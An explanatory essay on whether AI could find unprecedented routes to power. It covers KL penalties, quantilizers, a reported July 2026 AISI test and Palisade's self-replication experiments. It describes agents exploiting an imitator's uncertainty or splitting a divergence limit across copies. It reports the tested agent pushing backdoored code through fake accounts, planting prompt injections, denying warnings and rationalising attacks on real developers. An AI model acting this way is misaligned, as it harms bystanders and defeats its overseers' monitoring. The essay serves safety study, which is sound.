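People can also follow a finished proof without knowing how to find one. In the AFP interview, carried in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo says he would have preferred a human discoverer "who could explain their thought process". He thinks that process is often more valuable than the solution. The thought process would also matter to a defender, because understanding one strategy after an AI has used it may not help anyone predict the next.

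### Why a plan is harder to test than a proof

OpenAI's model found the proof, and a computer finished checking it in Lean a day later. Stefan Szeider of TU Wien, who expected the proof to hold up, pointed out that people must still confirm that the statement in Lean matches the one in the paper. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*. Comparing the two statements is a small job, whereas no program can confirm in advance that a plan for gaining power will work.

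Failed attempts at a proof also have few consequences. In its account of an earlier result on the Riemann zeta function, Anthropic reports that an employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When he asked it to try again, it coordinated about 60 subagents for a day and a half and found a new lower bound, but not a proof. If each of the 650 failures had been an action against a bank or a government, with a 1% chance of exposing the AI, the chance of all of them going unnoticed would have been 0.99⁶⁵⁰, or about one in 700.

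The 3-SAT algorithms did, in a sense, have to overcome an opponent, because their bounds hold even for a formula that someone has designed to be as hard as possible. But that opponent can't change the formula after choosing it, whereas someone defending a payment system can change the rules during an attack, phone a colleague or disconnect a machine. The attacker may not know that any of these is possible.

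A formula also contains all the information needed to solve it, but a planner in the world might lack information such as who else reads a stolen mailbox. An early mistake might not show for months, and by then it could be too late to start again.

An algorithm can also refute a hypothesis about very large inputs without being usable, whereas a plan for gaining power would be worthless if it needed resources on that scale. Dias and Lima calculated that, for formulas with a limited number of rules per switch, OpenAI's proof guarantees an improvement over trying every setting only when the number of switches and rules, written in binary, has more than a billion digits. For formulas with as many rules as switches, Majdoddin lowered the point at which Anthropic's bound beats the best older algorithms from 2³³⁸⁵⁸ rules to about 2⁴²⁰. That is still around 10¹²⁶ rules, while the observable universe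 has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

However, some steps in such a plan could be mathematical. Encryption depends on certain problems being hard, and one of the first things Williams asked OpenAI was whether its result affected encryption. The company had checked and was reasonably confident that it did not. But in July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos had developed an attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. A model could look for an attack on a cipher in private, test it on messages it had encrypted itself, and fail as often as necessary. Intercepting other people's messages and exploiting their contents would still expose it to opponents.

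## Penalising a model for departing from human behaviour

A developer who worries about strategies that no human would use could train a model to stay close to human behaviour. The developer starts with a base policy, which is trained to predict what humans would do. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to maximise its reward minus a penalty for how far its action probabilities have moved from those of the base policy. This penalty can have a lasting influence, unlike AlphaGo's human-trained network, whose influence was temporary. Developers of language models commonly use such a penalty to keep the text coherent and to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the reward.

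### The price of an unusual action

The usual charge is based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one policy's action probabilities depart from another's:

KL = sum over all actions *a* of π(a) × ln(π(a) / b(a))

Here b(a) is the probability the base policy gives an action a, π(a) is the probability the new policy gives it, and ln is the natural logarithm. The divergence is measured in nats, and it is 0 when the two policies are identical. A policy that always takes an action with a base probability of one half has a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.7 nats. If the action's base probability is one in ten thousand, like that of move 37, the divergence is about 9.2 nats. The divergence is infinite if the new policy ever takes an action that has zero probability under the base policy, but a language model gives every possible continuation at least a tiny probability.

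Training then looks for the policy with the highest average value of *Q* − λ × KL, where *Q* is an action's value and λ is the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof of what that policy is. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot improve the score, so Q(a) − λ × ln(π(a) / b(a)) must be the same for every action. Rearranging gives

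π(a) is proportional to b(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

Suppose the base policy gives one move a probability of 0.5 and another 0.0001, a ratio of 5,000. If the penalty has weight λ, the unusual move becomes as likely as the other once its value is higher by λ × ln 5,000, or about 8.5λ. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the base policy as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. On that view, enough evidence can overcome any prior above zero.

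The stronger the penalty (λ), the larger the reward lead an unusual move needs to catch up with the usual one. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the unusual move can never catch up at λ = 1, and at λ = 0.1 it needs a lead of 0.85. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.001 as a commonly used strength, at which a lead of 0.0085 is enough. At that strength, a lead of 0.1 would make one of two actions that humans are equally likely to take more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

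When two actions earn the same reward, the formula keeps their relative probabilities the same as under the base policy, whatever the value of λ. This is common because training on mathematics or code often gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that such training does not favour correct answers that are unlikely under the base policy over likely ones. If a familiar plan and a strange plan work equally well, the model therefore remains more likely to choose the familiar one.

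But if the usual plans stop working and earn 0, while a plan with a base probability of one in a million earns 1, the strange plan becomes the most likely choice at any penalty weight λ below about 0.07. So when the penalty is weak, defenders who block the well-known routes would make the model more likely to choose rare ones.

The formula describes the result of perfect training. Real training can reward a rare action only after the model happens to take it, as in the experiments on combining skills, so a model may never reach the optimum. It may also move further from the base policy than the optimum does. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model under a weak penalty more easily learns to put all its probability on a few valid outputs than to keep the base policy's variety. Reversing the divergence, so that it averages over the base policy's actions instead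 of the model's, doesn't prevent this. A bound in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) implies that if one strategy beats all the others by 0.1 and the penalty has a strength of 0.001, that strategy ends up with at least 99% of the probability.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites evidence that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. At the same distance, a model trained with the penalty scores better on the imperfect reward but does no better at what the developers wanted.

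### Twenty ordinary steps or one rare one

When a plan combines many steps, it matters what the penalty measures. If a human would take each of a plan's twenty steps with probability 0.5, the whole plan has a probability of 0.5²⁰, about one in a million, and a model that always follows it receives a penalty of 20 × 0.69 = 13.9 nats. The penalty is smaller, at 9.2 nats, for a plan with one step that a human would take with a probability of one in ten thousand, if a human would be certain to take all the others.

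| Plan | Least likely step | Probability of the whole plan | Cost of always following it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty steps at 0.5 | 1 in 2 | About 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.9 nats |
| One rare step | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 nats |

A monitor that stops any step with a human probability below 1% would catch the rare step, along with moves like move 37, but let the twenty-step plan through. A limit of 10 nats on the whole plan would do roughly the reverse, restricting new arrangements of ordinary steps.

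As with move 37, a low probability is not suspicious in itself. A model that chose among the steps as people do would follow the twenty-step plan once in a million tries and incur no penalty. The 13.9-nat penalty is for following the plan reliably.

The limit also applies to average divergence, so a model can depart far from the base policy some of the time and still stay within it. If it follows the twenty-step plan three quarters of the time and otherwise behaves exactly like the base policy, its divergence is about 9.8 nats, which is within a limit of 10.

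### Why a predictor of people must stay unsure

These calculations assume that the base policy accurately represents how people behave. In practice, it is a model trained on a limited record of human behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this gap between the model and actual human behaviour can make the penalty ineffective.

Penalising a model for diverging from a good imitation of humans does not guarantee that it stays close to the humans themselves. Suppose the trusted humans never take a certain action, and the base policy, having seen limited data, gives it a probability of 0.5%. The base policy still predicts the humans very well, and their divergence from it is only 0.005 nats. A model that takes the action 0.5% of the time matches the base policy perfectly and receives no penalty, but its divergence from the humans is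 infinite because they never take that action.

The problem is worst in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues consider an ideal imitator that entertains every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how people act. It gives a program of *n* bits a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so it favours simple explanations, and it shifts weight towards programs that predicted the record well. Now compare two hypotheses:

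- people act as they always have;
- people act as they always have until some event *E* happens, and from then on do whatever earns the most reward.

If *E* has never happened, past data cannot distinguish the two hypotheses, because both predicted that data equally well. The longer program is penalised only for its extra length. If it were 20 bits longer, it would have about a millionth of the weight of the shorter one.

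A reward-seeking agent can use this remaining doubt by behaving normally until *E* happens and then switching to maximising reward. The imitator assigns low probability to the agent's first actions after the switch, so they incur a large penalty. But those actions are also evidence for the second hypothesis, so the imitator soon assigns high probability to similar actions, and later ones add almost nothing to the penalty. With a 20-bit difference, the total penalty is at most about 13.9 nats, however long the agent continues. The twenty-step plan above incurs the same penalty, because each extra bit of program halves the hypothesis's weight just as each coin-flip step halves the plan's probability.

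Theorem 1 of the paper states this generally. After an unprecedented event *E*, for any level of reward below the maximum, some policy exceeds it while its lifetime divergence from the imitator stays below a multiple of

d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something. *U* is the agent's measure of success, and a program that just adds up rewards is very short. K(E) is small if the event is simple to describe. The last term involves the product of *v*, the target level of reward, and ξ, the probability the imitator gave to everything that has happened so far. This term is harder to judge, although adjusting *v* slightly can make the product a simpler number. The constant *d* covers the code for searching through plans.

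This bound doesn't depend on how safe the humans in the record were. The amount of data affects it only because the remaining unprecedented events become more complex as the record grows. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

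The theorem implies danger only under further assumptions. The reward must differ from what the designers want, and the ways of getting nearly the maximum reward must be harmful, for example because the agent can secure its reward only by taking control of the process that supplies it. The agent must also be able to find them. Also, the ideal imitator is a mathematical construction that no computer can run.

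The 20-bit figure is also far too low, since 20 bits is less than three characters of ordinary text. A hundred characters of code, at eight bits each, would take up to 555 nats. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a limit of 10 or 20 nats would fail against an agent that plans. It is more worrying for penalties that developers think of per token, because 555 nats spread over a million tokens of an agent's work is less than a thousandth of a nat per token.

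### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument using a version of Mixtral, an open language model, that had only learned to predict text. A trained agent played a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral played the student and also served as the base policy. After each student reply, another model rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

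The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token, as earlier work had done, but could not find a good setting. The agent either ignored the penalty once it found a rewarding strategy or never learned anything. They then capped the agent's total divergence over the whole conversation, at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

The agents allowed 20 nats learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student usually was too, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns 0.5. Empty replies are short, so many fit into one conversation. The agents used most of their 20 nats on the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself predicted more silence. They also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more replies. The agents allowed 10 nats had too few to change the spacing and could not make the silence reliable, but they used nearly all 10 trying.

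A limit of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base policy would do in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations of this sort. If they are right, the agents were further from human behaviour than their divergence from Mixtral indicated.

They also had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of transcripts. It rated the original Mixtral above the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and above the 20-nat agents 89%. When the conversations were made longer with the same total allowance, silence was about as frequent with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though the divergence per token had fallen. They therefore advise developers to think about total divergence.

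The agents used silence, a step every teacher knows, where a teacher would not, so they found a new arrangement of familiar steps, though of the simplest kind. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push a predictor of human text into a simple pattern and keep it there with little penalty, but it doesn't show that an agent could do the same with a complicated plan. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment did not test their claim that the most rewarding strategies tend to be simple, and that both the model and the training were too weak to produce the full failure.

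Some trained networks have the opposite fault. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, trained networks on demonstrations of tasks such as opening a door with a simulated robot hand. In positions far from the demonstrations, the networks predicted poorly but became more certain, when ideally they would have become less so. This made the penalty for departing from them so large that learning was slow and unstable. Such a penalty would leave an agent little room for strange behaviour in new situations, but only by holding it to a confident wrong guess about what a human would do. Replacing the networks with a statistical method that did become less certain fixed the problem for the robot hand. By Cohen and colleagues' argument, a more capable agent could exploit that uncertainty.

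### Asking a human instead

The proposed remedy keeps the penalty but changes the imitator. It comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. Their imitator keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the human and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them allows. The probabilities then add up to less than 100%, and with the remainder the imitator asks a human what to do. With three plausible hypotheses about an assistant who is tidying up a mailbox, it might work like this:

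| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis C | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive the old messages | 70% | 80% | 100% | 70% |
| Delete the whole mailbox | 30% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask a human | – | – | – | 30% |

If the true description of the human is among the hypotheses, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the human would. Any agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the human, so limiting the first also limits the second. The imitator gives zero probability to any action the human would never take, so an agent under this limit cannot take that action, however large the reward. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

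The imitator asks less often as it learns. If you cube its probability of asking at each step and add the results over all time, the total is finite. An agent that asked with probability 1/√t at step *t* would meet this condition, and it would still ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps and never stop asking altogether.

Nobody has tested the scheme, because no one knows how to compute a good approximation of it. An obvious substitute is to train several models and use the lowest probability any of them gives. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the same hypothesis might be missing from all of the models.

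More recent work makes the reward cautious instead of restricting the behaviour. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained a reward model to give low estimates for answers unlike those in its training data. The KL penalty made the policy much better when the reward model was ordinary, but the policy trained with the pessimistic model did better without the penalty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar idea when a program picks the best of many answers written by a model. The program lowers an answer's score when its estimate of the answer's quality is uncertain. These methods appeal to developers who want better results than people get. They offer less protection against unfamiliar routes to power, because a reward model could confidently rate an outcome as good with little information about how the agent achieved it.

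The same tension came up in a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. One commenter thought the plan would work only until someone wanted an AI to do what they could not do themselves. People can recognise a cure for malaria or a won game of chess even if they would not have taken the same steps to get there, and the commenter thought many normal goals could be reached by abnormal means. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this and promise only "decently-superhuman performance". Another commenter suggested applying the penalty to summaries as well as to single tokens. Each further silence from the teacher looks likely given the silence before it, but a summary such as "the teacher said nothing all lesson" would probably stand out as unusual.

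### Sampling from the best human actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different restriction in a paper for a 2016 workshop, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. She called an agent that follows it a quantilizer. It works as follows:

1. Start with the actions a human might take and the probability of each.
2. Sort them by how well the agent expects them to work.
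3. Keep the best actions, down to the point where their human probabilities add up to a fraction *q*.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its human probability.

With *q* = 1 the agent simply imitates people. As *q* shrinks towards zero, it comes closer to always taking the best action available.

A quantilizer comes with a guarantee about harms that nobody thought to include in its goal. The actions it keeps have a total human probability of *q*, so it divides each of their probabilities by *q* to make them add up to 100%. The other actions drop to zero. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was for the human. If c(a) is the hidden cost of an action, and no cost is negative, then

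expected cost = sum of π(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum of b(a) × c(a)

The last sum is the expected harm from letting the human act. If a human would cause a disaster once in a billion decisions, an agent that samples from the best 1% of the human's possible actions would cause one at most once in ten million, and this limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are disastrous.

A KL limit offers no such guarantee for single actions. A quantilizer that samples from the best 1% of whole plans has a divergence of at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, and could follow the twenty-step plan from earlier at most once in about 10,000 tries. An agent with a KL limit of 4.6 nats could follow it about 38% of the time.

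The protection is weaker if the agent quantilizes one step at a time. Sampling from the better half of human actions at each of twenty steps can make a plan about a million (2²⁰) times as likely as it was for a human. MIRI lists repeated decisions as a case that quantilizers handle badly, along with cases where ordinary human actions tend to have very good or very bad results. *When to use quantilization*, a LessWrong post, adds that the method beats imitation only if some fairly common human actions do much better than average. If hidden effects can be enormously good as well as enormously bad, only exact imitation offers any guarantee.

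A quantilizer could still find a new route to power, but its safety guarantee would weaken as it searched for plans that humans would follow more rarely. To reliably follow a plan that a human would follow one time in a million, it would need a *q* of about a millionth, and the bound would then allow a million times the human's expected harm. MIRI expected that a model of human behaviour would give seizing resources a very low probability, so a quantilizer would seldom do it, but that depends on the model's accuracy. If an imperfect imitator gave a probability of one in ten thousand to a harmful action that no human would take, an agent sampling from its best 1% could take that action up to 1% of the time.

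### Situations no human has been in

Training a model only to imitate humans, with no added reward, avoids much of this trouble. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that no human has ever gained control over all of humanity, so an AI that did so would be imitating humans very poorly. A good imitator might write a story in which an AI takes over the world, but the story would not contain a plan that works, because human authors don't know one.

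The argument is weaker than it looks, since people may have lacked the ability to take control rather than the desire. No one in history could make a thousand copies of themselves, and a plan that fails for one person acting alone might succeed for an AI that could.

None of these papers tests a penalty in such cases, but one can infer that it is least reliable there, because human records contain the least information about situations that only an AI can be in. A predictor of human behaviour has only fiction and speculation to draw on for what people would do if they had copies of themselves. "Another copy of this agent is now running" is also a short description of an event with no precedent in those records, the kind of event to which Theorem 1 applies most strongly. An imitator that asks for help would ask most often at such moments, but the humans who answered would have no experience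 of the situation either.

An ordinary-looking action can also have an unusual effect. System administrators copy files between servers every day, so a command that does this has a high probability under a model of human behaviour. If the files are the agent's own weights, the numbers that make up its neural network, the same command may be a step towards self-replication. A penalty based on the command's text would be almost the same in both cases.

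The limit is also harder to enforce when a model runs as several copies. If each copy has its own limit of 10 nats, twenty copies can divide the twenty-step plan among them. Each copy takes one step that a human would take half the time, which uses 0.7 nats of its limit. Together they complete a plan that would have put a single agent over the limit. To prevent this, a developer would have to apply one limit to all the copies jointly.

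## An attack built from known steps in a July 2026 test

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to carry out an attack on the open internet using steps that were all familiar to security engineers. The agent ran on Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to selected cybersecurity partners. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well the model could break into computers. The agent submitted malicious code to a real software project, then used fake accounts to press the maintainer, who decides which changes go in, to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

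### What the agent was asked to do, and what it did

The task was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which an agent must retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated company network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models attempted it in 122 runs, 43 of them with Mythos 5. AISI left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure everything the models could do. It did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that no permitted route to the flag existed.

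The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes how the agent chose its target. It searched the internet for anything connected to the exercise and found a project whose name matched a keyword. That led it to a second developer, whose email provider appeared in the simulated network's records. Neither developer was involved in the test. The agent decided to hide malicious code in software that one of them maintained, wait for a machine inside the exercise to install the update, and take control of that machine.

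The agent worked on this for 34 hours. It proposed a change to the software that combined a real bug fix with the hidden code. A second account, posing as a user, said it had checked the code and found nothing wrong, and the first account thanked it. The agent also sent the developers messages and files under false names, and left hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read the project. When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, rewrote the record of its changes and tried again with different code.

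AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in a single run. Mythos 5 took the other 17, and the one agent that attacked the software project took most of those. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the 17 actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

### The XZ Utils precedent

In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. It would have let anyone with a secret key run commands on affected servers. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had added it. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether the same people ran the accounts that helped Jia Tan, though investigators suspect they did.

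| Stage | XZ Utils, 2021–2024 | Mythos 5, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a project | Widely installed software with one overstretched maintainer | A small project that matched a keyword |
| Winning trust | More than two years of useful contributions | One working bug fix, in the same change as the malicious code |
| Applying pressure | Other accounts complained of slow progress and urged the maintainer to share control | A second account vouched for the code, and messages urged the developers to accept it |
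| Getting the code in | Jia Tan had become a maintainer and published it directly | The agent needed the maintainer's approval and never got it |
| Reaching the target | Accounts asked Linux distributions to adopt the new version | The agent counted on an update that no machine in the exercise would install |
| Discovery | Freund investigated logins that took half a second too long | A bystander examined the code |

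In broad outline, the agent's plan was already documented. Everything from the helpful contributor to the poisoned update appeared in the XZ Utils case, which newspapers and security researchers covered at length. Attacks that reach their victims through trusted software are older still. Vanderlee and Carrera (2026) describe the compromises of SolarWinds in 2020 and 3CX in 2023 as watershed cases in *Batten Down Your Packages*. An AI agent had also put pressure on a maintainer before. Anthropic recounts how one published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, after he rejected its code.

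At the level of detail that would help a defender, the 2026 plan was a new arrangement of known steps. The largest change was that it moved faster, which made it worse, because an AI can write a bug fix in minutes but can't make a maintainer trust a new account any sooner. Jia Tan spent years earning the power to publish code without anyone's approval, whereas a stranger with one bug fix still had to get past a reviewer.

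The hidden instructions for coding assistants were a better adaptation. Security engineers had a name for this step, prompt injection, but it would have been of little use against XZ Utils in 2022. In 2026 the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for Claude, which suggested that an AI assistant was reading the project.

Agents in separate runs also helped one another. One left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that a Mythos 5 agent had published its login details for this purpose. Criminals also leave things for accomplices to collect, but they have to recruit the accomplices first, whereas here other instances of the same model were already working towards the same flag. This cooperation is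 the only part of the episode that comes close to an AI-specific affordance. A competent human team could have done the rest, including the attack on the software project, which didn't depend on the cooperation.

Mythos 5 had very probably read about XZ Utils during training. It could have recalled that case and modified it, or put the steps together from general knowledge of hacking, and its actions would look much the same either way.

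The agent carried out individual steps better than it combined them. Its fake identities and cover story were competent, but even if the maintainer had accepted the code, no machine in the exercise would have installed it. The plan was also familiar, and people who maintain open-source software know to be suspicious of unsolicited code. AISI nevertheless thought the margin between failure and success was narrow in several of the cases, because it depended on people being vigilant.

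### Telling the model that its target was real

AISI then studied the incident as a failure of alignment. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack from the point where the agent was about to submit its malicious code. When an agent's history grows too long, the model replaces it with a summary and continues from that. The researchers edited this summary and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator generated the outside world's responses so that no replay touched the internet.

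The researchers first replaced misleading words in the summary, such as "personas" for the two developers. They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the developers were not authorised targets and that the attack would affect real people. With all 16, Mythos 5 still continued the attack or preparations for it in all 25 replays. Using fewer clarifications did not change how often it attacked.

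The clarifications about the victim had no measurable effect on whether the model attacked, but they did change what it said. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it separately about the same situation, about four clarifications were enough for it to answer more than half the time that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, and the model attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

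According to one of the 16 clarifications, nothing in the exercise would install the software, so the attack could not lead to the flag. Mythos 5 continued anyway, but the summary it was reading still listed the attack among the next steps, alongside facts that conflicted with that plan. The model seems to have been finishing what it had started more than carefully pursuing a goal.

Anthropic independently replayed the incident from one point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Mythos 5 was therefore likely to begin the attack once it had reached that point, although few of the original 43 runs got there.

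### Newer models

Other models also showed Mythos 5's mismatch between words and actions. Six of the seven models that AISI compared often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in just three of them, all from Anthropic.

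AISI also built 100 simulated hacking challenges in which earlier attempts had failed, and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
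| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 (Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5) almost never attacked. They were also much more likely to suspect that the challenge was a test of their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot separate the two explanations with their data, so the newer models may behave differently when they don't suspect a test.

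For OpenAI's models, by contrast, the rate rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 32% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5 had held back mostly because it met or expected practical obstacles, which may have deterred the more skilled GPT-6 Astra less. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs the model correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might act differently on the real internet.

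### Why it went ahead

The most charitable explanation is that Mythos 5 thought the setting was staged. It was taking part in a hacking competition, where the targets normally belong to the organisers. In similar incidents that Anthropic investigated in September, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had connected it. However, AISI's agent had noticed evidence against this explanation. iTnews quotes it reasoning that GitHub, which hosts the project, was probably "genuinely real", although the agent seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise.

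The replays show that an honest mistake doesn't fully explain the attack. If the attack had depended on believing that the maintainer was fictional, evidence that he was real should have reduced it. But a model's answer to a direct question may not reflect what it assumes in the middle of a long task, so Järviniemi and colleagues also questioned Mythos 5 after every turn of the replays that had all 16 clarifications. The longer it spent on the attack, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated. Another Claude model judged that, in 18 of those 25 replays, what Mythos 5 had observed along the way was evidence against any link between the maintainer and the exercise.

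They call this motivated reasoning. They listed 15 bad arguments that models gave about the maintainer, and all 15 favoured the conclusion that he was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's file of instructions for Claude as evidence, though many human programmers keep one. Some arguments were circular, such as the argument that a real competition would never authorise an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer could not be a stranger. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain them.

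Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured reasoning that lets a model finish its task, whether or not the reasoning is sound. Reinforcement learning could produce this if the reward depends only on the flag. They also suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. Their evidence for either idea is indirect, because they don't know how Anthropic trained the model.

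The difficulty of the task mattered too, since AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. But difficulty can't be the whole cause, because some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions to solve the challenge as intended.

Motivated reasoning can make it harder for overseers to identify an agent's dangerous plans by reading them. Mythos 5 wrote its plan in ordinary language but described the victim as part of an exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed one of the company's own earlier incidents for this reason. Anthropic maintains that its internal systems would have immediately flagged the behaviour in AISI's test, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

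### A flag, not a foothold

None of this is strong evidence that Mythos 5 wanted power. Everything it tried to gain was a means to the flag. An agent that wanted control of many computers would have done better to attack popular software, as Jia Tan did, than a small project with a suggestive name. AISI also found that no agent tried to break out of the test environment or attack the institute's own systems. Agents usually obeyed the explicit ban, though an agent that wanted power might do the same if it suspected someone was watching.

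The attack would still have given the agent some power if it had succeeded. The hidden code would have compromised anyone who later downloaded the software, including people the agent had no reason to target.

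## Models that copy themselves to other machines

An agent that broke into other people's computers, as Mythos 5 tried to do in AISI's test, could install a copy of itself there and keep running after its operators shut down the original. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, told language models to do this in a laboratory. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026) reports that the best open model tested produced a working copy of itself in a third of its attempts, on target machines that the researchers had made easy to break into.

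### The task

A working copy needs the model's weights, the harness that turns the model into an agent, and a prompt with instructions. Palisade instructed the agent to break into a named target machine, collect the login details stored there, and use them to install a full copy of the model and its harness. The agent had to work out how to do each step without help.

Each target ran a small web application with one planted weakness and no added defences. The weaknesses came from four common categories in the OWASP Top 10, a programmers' list of web-security risks, so they all had names. So did the later steps, such as logging in, transferring files and starting a program. The prompt supplied the broad plan, so the experiment tests whether a model can carry it out from beginning to end. It gives little evidence about whether a model would think of copying itself.

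Air and colleagues tracked eight milestones. The table shows the share of runs that reached each one, excluding runs in which the model refused the task.

| Milestone | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.6-27B | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the web application | 96% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Obtained login details | 72% | 58% | 100% | 97% |
| Logged in to the machine | 66% | 58% | 100% | 97% |
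| Gained full control of it | 64% | 58% | 100% | 97% |
| Found the model files to copy | 26% | 56% | 97% | 97% |
| Copied the weights across | 19% | 56% | 22% | 97% |
| Started the model on the target | 19% | 33% | 11% | 94% |
| Got an answer from the copy | 19% | 33% | 6% | 81% |

Qwen3.5-122B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, usually failed after breaking in but before copying. It gained full control in 30 of 47 runs, but found the model files in only 12. The agent that broke in was supposed to start a second agent, with an empty memory, and give it the login details so it could do the copying. In half of the 30 runs, the second agent never started. As in the experiments on combining skills, the model could succeed at one stage and still fail at the next.

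The smaller Qwen3.6-27B broke in slightly less often but started the second agent in 27 of the 28 runs in which it gained control. It ran in a different harness, so this success may not be due entirely to the model. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the handover to agents running out of memory for text or to file transfers timing out.

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, already broke into the target machine every time. The overall success rate rose from 6% for Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6, released nine months later, entirely because of improvement at the copying stage. At this stage the agent has to move very large files, install software that fits the machine and notice when something hasn't worked. This is the kind of work a system administrator does, and it involves no deception or clever attack.

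### Whose copy was it?

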